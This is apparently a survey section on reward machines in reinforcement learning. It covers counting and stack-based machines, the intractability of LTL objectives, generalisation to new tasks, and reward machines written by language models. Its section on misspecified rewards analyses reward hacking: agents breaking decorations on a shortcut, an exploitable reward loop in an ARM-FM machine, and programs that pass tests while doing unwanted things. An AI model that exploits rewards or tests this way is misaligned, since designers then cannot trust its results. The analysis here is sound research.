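An open-ended agent is one whose tasks, relevant events and success criteria nobody has listed beforehand. An office robot with the instruction "help the staff this week" would be an example. The agent in Office World, by contrast, has four tasks, eight events and a reward of 1 for finishing. The argument that such benchmarks reveal little about the robot has four premises:

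1. The benchmark tasks need only a few machine states, while some tasks need more than any finite machine has.
2. Agents face the same tasks in testing as in training.
3. Somebody has to write the reward machine, or at least list the events for it.
4. The experiments take for granted that the machine rewards what its designer wants.

All four fit the original experiments. Later researchers have found ways to avoid relying on small machines, fixed tasks and handwritten machines, but each has drawbacks. If a machine rewards the wrong thing, its simple structure makes the mistake easier to find but does not prevent it.

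### Counting without a limit

The largest machine in the original benchmarks has 27 states. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that no reward machine, however large, can express a reward that depends on an unbounded count of the agent's visits to a state.

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) introduces a task of this kind in Office World. Each episode starts with a random number of items in the mail room. The agent must collect them all, make exactly one coffee for each item, and then deliver everything to the staff. It fails if it makes the wrong number of coffees or breaks a decoration.

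A short proof shows why a finite machine cannot handle every number of items. Suppose a machine with k states could.

1. Note the machine's state after the agent has collected 1, 2, 3 and so on up to k + 1 items. There are k + 1 counts but only k states, so two different counts, i and j, must lead to the same state.
2. Now let the agent make i coffees and i deliveries. Starting from the same state, the same events always produce the same rewards.
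3. An agent that collected i items should succeed, and one that collected j should fail. The machine rewards both equally, so it is wrong about one of them.

Adding states only raises the number of items at which the machine goes wrong.

Bester and colleagues solve this by adding counters, which are whole numbers that a transition can raise, lower or compare with zero. Their machine for the mail task has two counters and three working states, for collecting mail, making coffee and delivering. One way to use the counters is to add 1 to the first for each item of mail, move 1 from the first to the second for each coffee, and subtract 1 from the second for each delivery. The agent has made enough coffee when the first counter reaches zero, and it has finished the task when the second does.

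In practice, every count has a limit. If the mail room never holds more than ten items, a finite machine with 66 working states is enough, assuming the agent must finish each stage before starting the next. A limit of 100 items requires 5,151 states. Bester and colleagues also cap the length of an episode, which limits how high their counters can go.

Counters make the machine much easier to write, but they do not make the learning problem smaller. The agent still needs separate Q-values for different counter values, because the best action depends on how many coffees are left to make. With at most ten items, the three-state machine and its counters can be in the same 66 situations as the finite machine.

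This makes the reported gains in learning speed hard to interpret. In one experiment, the agent had to visit the letter A some number of times, then B, then C, and then D as many times as it had visited A. Over 40 runs, Bester and colleagues' method needed fewer steps than methods based on reward machines. But their method used one counting machine for every length of the task, while the others had to learn a separate machine and policy for each length. A single finite machine covering all lengths up to a limit would have been a closer comparison. They also report faster learning on the mail task over five runs, but the reason is less clear there, since a finite machine that stores the same counts should lead to the same Q-learning updates.

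### Remembering a path

Other tasks require the agent to remember the order of events as well as a number. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze in which the agent must find a treasure and then retrace its path to the exit.

Their machine has a stack, a list where it can add or remove items only at the top. If the agent reaches the treasure by going up, up and right, the stack holds "right, up, up", with the latest move on top. The agent must now reverse the top move by going left. The machine then removes that move, and the agent goes down twice.

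With four directions and paths of up to ten steps, the stack can have about 1.4 million different contents, so an agent that takes the whole stack into account has a very large table to fill. But the top item alone determines the next step back, and it has only five possible values, including an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues trained agents that saw the whole stack, agents that saw only the top item, and agents that used counting machines.

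| Agent | 5 × 5 maze | 10 × 10 maze | 20 × 20 maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, top item only | learned | learned | learned |
| Stack, all items | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters, Q-learning | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters, counterfactual experience | failed | failed | failed |

In theory, the counting machines are the most powerful of these. A machine with two counters can simulate any computer program, which a machine with one stack cannot do. But to store a path, the counting machine must encode it as a single number, and the number of operations needed to update that number grows exponentially with the path's length. Episodes also had limited computing time, so the agents with counters probably ran out of time before learning much.

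These results only partly answer the objection about finite machines. Some machines can express any task a computer could check. The harder problem is finding a small summary of the past that still lets the agent act well. In the maze, a person could see that the top of the stack was enough. Varricchione and colleagues also describe a way to calculate whether a summary is enough, but it requires the environment's transition probabilities and a limit on the size of the stack.

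They also tested a machine with a stack in a version of Water World. The agent touches eight numbered balls in any order, and the stack records whether each number was odd or even. The agent must then touch an "odd" or "even" ball to match each record, starting with the latest. On the larger of two maps, the agent with the machine learned the task, while an agent with a recurrent neural network for memory did not. The machine was built to store what the task requires, so the test does not show how much of the advantage came from the stack and how much from not having to learn what to remember. A finite machine with at most 765 working states could track the same information, because there are only eight balls.

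### Rules with no deadline

An open-ended agent may also have to follow a rule, such as "never break a decoration", for as long as it runs. Unlike counting, this rule is easy for a finite machine to express, but no amount of experience can guarantee that the agent has learned to obey it.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove this for linear temporal logic. Their example has two actions that almost always do nothing. On each try, one has a small probability p of taking the agent to its goal, and the other has the same probability of trapping it somewhere else forever. The agent does not know which is which. If p is 0.0001, there is only about a 10% chance that either happens in 1,000 tries. However many tries we allow, p could be so small that the agent would most likely still be guessing.

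If the goal is to get there eventually, the guess determines whether the agent succeeds, because the right action is certain to succeed in the long run and the wrong one never does. Yang and colleagues prove that a guarantee after finitely many steps is possible only for formulas that can be settled in a fixed number of steps, such as "a is true now and at the next step".

The benchmarks avoid this problem by discounting rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the right action in the example is worth only about 0.001, because success usually comes so late. So an agent that guesses wrongly is still close to optimal. QR-Max's guarantee relies on discounting in the same way. Anyone who wants an agent that never breaks a decoration, not just one that rarely breaks one early on, needs a further assumption about the environment, such as a lower limit on p.

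### Machines the agent has never seen

In 2022, Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to learn a policy that works for new reward machines. The difficulty is that their agents tie what they learn to the states of a particular machine. QRM has one table for each machine state, so it has no tables for the states of a new machine. CRM's neural network takes the machine state as an input, but the state u₂ may mean "carrying coffee" in one machine and "has visited A and B" in another.

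An agent that can deliver coffee should already know most of what it needs to deliver mail, since both tasks end at the office. To reuse that knowledge, it needs a task description that shows what the two have in common. In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) describe the task with a temporal logic formula, which the policy receives along with its observation of the environment. The formula for "coffee, then office" contains the formula for "office", so the network may recognise a familiar part in a new task. To reduce the experience needed in the target environment, they first train the network to handle formulas in general, without using that environment.

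The agents learned to follow formulas that had not appeared in training, in both grid and continuous environments. The largest set of possible tasks had about 10³⁹ members, so training could cover only a tiny fraction of it. But a set that large can be built from a few kinds of events. For example, 12 events can form about 7 × 10³⁸ different sequences of length 36. The results are therefore strong evidence that agents can recombine familiar events, but they provide no evidence about how agents handle new ones.

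*Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, by Li, Klassen and colleagues, describes several other approaches to new tasks. Yalcinkaya and colleagues also train one policy on many generated tasks, but they give it a compositional automata embedding, which is a numerical summary of an automaton, instead of a formula. This is close to what the 2022 reward-machine paper described as missing. In DeepLTL, Jackermeier and Abate train reusable skills that a planner can use for a new task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues combine existing value functions to solve any reward-machine task without further training, but only if a fixed list of goal states covers every task.

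Tasks can also be new because they are longer. Varricchione and colleagues trained agents to make four deliveries on a 20 by 20 grid and then tested them on eight. Each delivery goes to a type of place, such as a clothing store, and the grid may have several of that type. The agents with separate policies for separate stages, as in HRM, learned to complete the longer task consistently. Those with ordinary Q-learning improved but did not reach that consistency. The stage policies receive only the next delivery on the stack, so their input is much the same for a list of eight as for a list of four.

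When training also used eight deliveries, agents whose higher policy could see the next two deliveries learned faster than those that could see only one. Varricchione and colleagues think seeing the second delivery helped the agents choose which place to visit, the same problem as with the nearest coffee machine. The advantage disappeared with four deliveries in training, perhaps because the agents had seen fewer of the possible pairs of deliveries.

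Agents can thus handle new arrangements of known events, and sometimes longer ones. The robot from the beginning of this section would also meet events that nobody had named. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, by Li and colleagues, comes closer to this situation because the agent learns its labelling function from recorded episodes in which people or some other process have marked when each event was true. For a new reward machine, the agent then practises in the environment and rewards itself according to the events it detects.

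Many of these events rarely happen by chance. A robot arm moving at random will almost never pick up a block, so rewarding progress through the machine does not help it start. Li and colleagues therefore use the recordings to estimate, for each event, how close the agent is to making it true or false. Five events require ten value functions. The agent combines these to estimate how close it is to each available transition, adds a rough value for the machine state that follows, and uses the best result to shape its reward.

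Agents given only 350 labelled episodes of a simulated robot arm learned behaviours that appeared in none of the recordings, while methods that did not break tasks into parts failed. This considerably reduces the work of defining events. But the list of events is still fixed before training, and the agent has to practise each new task before it can do it.

### Letting a language model write the machine

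Writing a reward machine by hand is slow for large tasks. People can instead write a formula and translate it into a machine, but *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) points out that this typically produces large machines that are hard to interpret. Its method keeps the machine small by using formulas only to define the machine's events, such as keeping a safe distance from the nearest car for several seconds. A person still has to write both the machine and the formulas.

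Language models can do more of this work. In 2023, Bester and colleagues had ChatGPT turn a description of a simple mail delivery in Office World into a machine. Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, extended the idea to much richer environments:

1. A person describes the task and supplies a picture of the environment and details of the simulator's code.
2. One model writes a reward machine and a second model criticises it. They repeat this for several rounds, and a person can take over as the critic.
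3. The model also writes a short Python function to detect each event, and an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up the blue key".
4. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. It receives the machine's rewards in addition to those of the environment, and a numerical encoding of the current instruction.

The encoding helps the agent transfer what it has learned, because similar instructions have similar encodings. An agent that can pick up a red key can learn to pick up a blue one faster, even if the two instructions belong to different reward machines.

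GPT-4o wrote all the machines in the table except those for XLand-MiniGrid, where Creus Castanver and colleagues used smaller open models. Each result is an average of three runs.

| Environment | Tasks | Result with the generated machine | Human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, DoorKey | find a key, open a door, reach a goal | better than all baselines at every grid size | none |
| MiniGrid, longer tasks | three tasks with keys, doors and obstacles | near-perfect reward; baselines made no progress | two machines corrected |
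| Craftium, a 3D world like Minecraft | collect wood, stone and iron, then mine a diamond | completed consistently; the baseline made little progress | none |
| Meta-World, a simulated robot arm | five tasks such as putting an object on a shelf | higher success rates on most tasks | rewards rescaled |
| XLand-MiniGrid | up to ten tasks at once | success rate stayed high as tasks were added | none |

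Most of the baselines received a reward only at the end of the task, so they had less information about how to solve it. Much of the method's advantage may come from its extra rewards. An experiment in XLand-MiniGrid tested the method's two parts separately. Agents given only the encoded instructions soon did badly as the number of tasks grew. Those given only the extra rewards did better but still struggled because they could not tell which subgoal was active. Only agents given both kept a high success rate on ten tasks.

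Creus Castanver and colleagues also trained an agent on two XLand-MiniGrid tasks, then gave it the reward machine for a third task that combined familiar subgoals. The agent solved the third task without further training. This is direct evidence that a policy can work with a reward machine it was not trained on, which was the open problem in 2022, but it comes from one combination of subgoals in one environment.

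The amount of human help varied. In one MiniGrid task, the model's output did not account for the possibility that the agent might drop a key after picking it up. In another, the machine gave too few rewards along the way, so a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. In the robot tasks, the agent learned to grasp the object but left it where it was, so a person changed the sizes of the rewards.

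The Craftium machine needed no corrections, which Creus Castanver and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's knowledge of games like Minecraft. In a world with unfamiliar recipes, the model would have to guess the order of the subgoals. The agent would then need to detect any errors in the machine from experience, as JIRP and ISA do.

The event detectors also read the simulator's internal data, which a real robot would not have. To check whether a door is open, for example, one function searches the whole map, including squares that the agent cannot see. The experiments therefore avoid the problem of wrongly detected events.

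To test the models on a larger scale, Creus Castanver and colleagues had them write reward machines for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks without human help. Another language model checked the machines and rated those from larger models correct more often. It could have accepted machines that look sensible but do not work. The multi-task training used only ten of the 1,000 tasks.

The environments in the ARM-FM experiments are far more complex than Craft World, but the tasks are not. The machines printed in the paper have between four and six states, fewer than the machine for making a bed in Craft World. The diamond task is a fixed sequence of four subgoals. ARM-FM therefore shows that language models can write small machines for complex environments, but it does not show how well they would write machines with dozens of states.

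### When the machine rewards the wrong thing

An agent can satisfy a reward machine perfectly and still do something its designer would not want. Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that a designer may forget to penalise some unwanted change, so that the best policy under the machine has harmful side effects, and that an agent may find unintended ways to earn reward. They write that reward machines do not in general solve this problem, although they may make it easier to describe tasks that unfold over time.

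Suppose the designer of the coffee task leaves out the rule about decorations. A delivery that avoids the decorations takes 13 steps, and a shortcut across one takes 11. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward is worth 0.28 at the start of the longer route and 0.35 at the start of the shortcut. The agent learns to break the decoration on every trip, and it still gets a perfect score when measured against the best policy for this reward machine.

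The designer can fix that mistake by adding a state for broken decorations, but a new state doesn't help when the events themselves leave something out. If the office had a white carpet and the robot dripped coffee on it, none of the eight events in Office World would record the damage. No reward machine built on those events could penalise it, whether the machine was designed by hand or inferred. To add the missing event, the designer would first have to realise that carpets matter. It is easy to list everything that might matter in a small grid, but nobody can do that for the places where an open-ended agent works.

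A language model can make such mistakes too. One of the machines printed in the ARM-FM paper, for moving an object with the robot arm, contains this loop:

| What happens | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The hand comes near the object | u₀ → u₁ | 0.2 |
| The hand grasps the object | u₁ → u₂ | 0.4 |
| The hand lets go | u₂ → u₀ | −0.4 |

The agent gains 0.2 each time it goes round this loop, so fifteen rounds earn 3.0, more than the 2.9 that the machine gives for moving the object to its target without mistakes. Discounting, the time each grasp takes and the environment's own reward for success may still make completing the task the better choice. Creus Castanver and colleagues prove that the extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if no loop has a positive total and the final reward is larger than anything the agent can earn without finishing. They state that all the machines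 in their experiments meet the condition on loops, but this one does not, so the proof does not cover it, although they instruct the second model to check for this kind of loophole. Changing the penalty for letting go to −0.6 would remove the gain from the loop.

They do not report that any agent exploited it, and the agents with this machine generally succeeded more often than those without. The printed Craftium machine has a different error. It assigns the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to transitions that do not exist, so taken literally it gives 0.25 for wood and nothing for the rest. The trained agent completed the whole sequence, so the training code probably differed from the printed version.

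The main advantage of an explicit machine is that people can check it for errors like these. Anyone can find the loop by adding three numbers, and a short program could check every loop in a machine. If the reward came from a neural network, a designer would probably notice the problem only after an agent had exploited it. Such checks can find contradictions and rewards for going in circles, but not omissions such as the carpet.

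Learning what the events mean adds another way for the reward to differ from what the designer intended. The agents in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* reward themselves whenever their own detector signals success. If the detector mistakes a hand beside a block for a hand holding it, the agent is rewarded for stopping beside the block, and no outside reward corrects this.

In 2022, Toro Icarte and colleagues suggested that future work could combine reward machines with human demonstrations or feedback. For example, a person could draw the states and transitions, and the agent could infer the rewards from an expert's behaviour. If the expert always walked round the carpet, the agent would have evidence of a preference that the designer forgot to write down. This would still depend on the expert encountering the relevant situations.

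### What small benchmarks are good for

The case for Office World is that researchers can compute the best policy exactly, so they can detect even small inefficiencies. The option-based learner delivers the coffee every time, but it takes 25 steps, and researchers can tell that this is inefficient only because they know the best route takes 13. Nobody knows the shortest way to a diamond in a randomly generated Craftium world, so an agent with the same flaw there would count as successful.

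Small worlds also let researchers change one thing at a time. R-Max and QR-Max, for example, differ mainly in one built-in fact, so the gap between their results measures how much that fact helps. Parac and colleagues could lower the reliability of a single sensor and keep everything else the same. Larger environments allow such experiments too, as the XLand-MiniGrid test of rewards and instructions shows, but each run takes far more compute. ARM-FM used three runs per setting, which leaves a lot of room for chance, whereas Toro Icarte and colleagues could do 60 in Office World.

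Failures in these worlds are more informative than successes. An agent can master the original Office World by recording what each move does, so solving it is little evidence that a method will work in harder environments. A method that fails there, with only 108 squares and a handful of events, will usually do worse in a larger world. Prob-IRM's trouble with patrols of five locations is a good reason to doubt that it could handle a robot's tasks over a working week.

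However, a failure carries over only if its cause does. QRM missed the better coffee machine in Trapasso and colleagues' maze because it explored too little, and different settings might have fixed this. The counting machines failed in the larger mazes partly because computing time was limited. Some causes also disappear when an agent starts with general knowledge. Q-learning does badly in Craft World because it has to find the right sequence by chance, while GPT-4o started with the information that a player needs wood and stone before iron. The benchmarks are most useful for studying problems that general knowledge does not solve, such as choosing a subgoal without considering the next one, or relying on a sensor that repeats the same mistake.

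Researchers who study language-model agents measure long tasks differently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. These horizons have grown quickly in recent years.

Two of the four premises don't hold for METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. The agent can write notes and programs as it works, so no small machine limits what it can keep track of, and it doesn't need a separate policy for each task. The premise about writing the machine applies in a weaker form, because nobody has to list the subgoals, but somebody still has to choose each task and decide how to score it. The score can also still differ from the intention, since a program can pass its tests and do something its users never wanted. METR compares models with skilled people rather than with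 a calculated optimum, so a model could take a needlessly long route through a day-long task, like the 25-step coffee route, and still pass.
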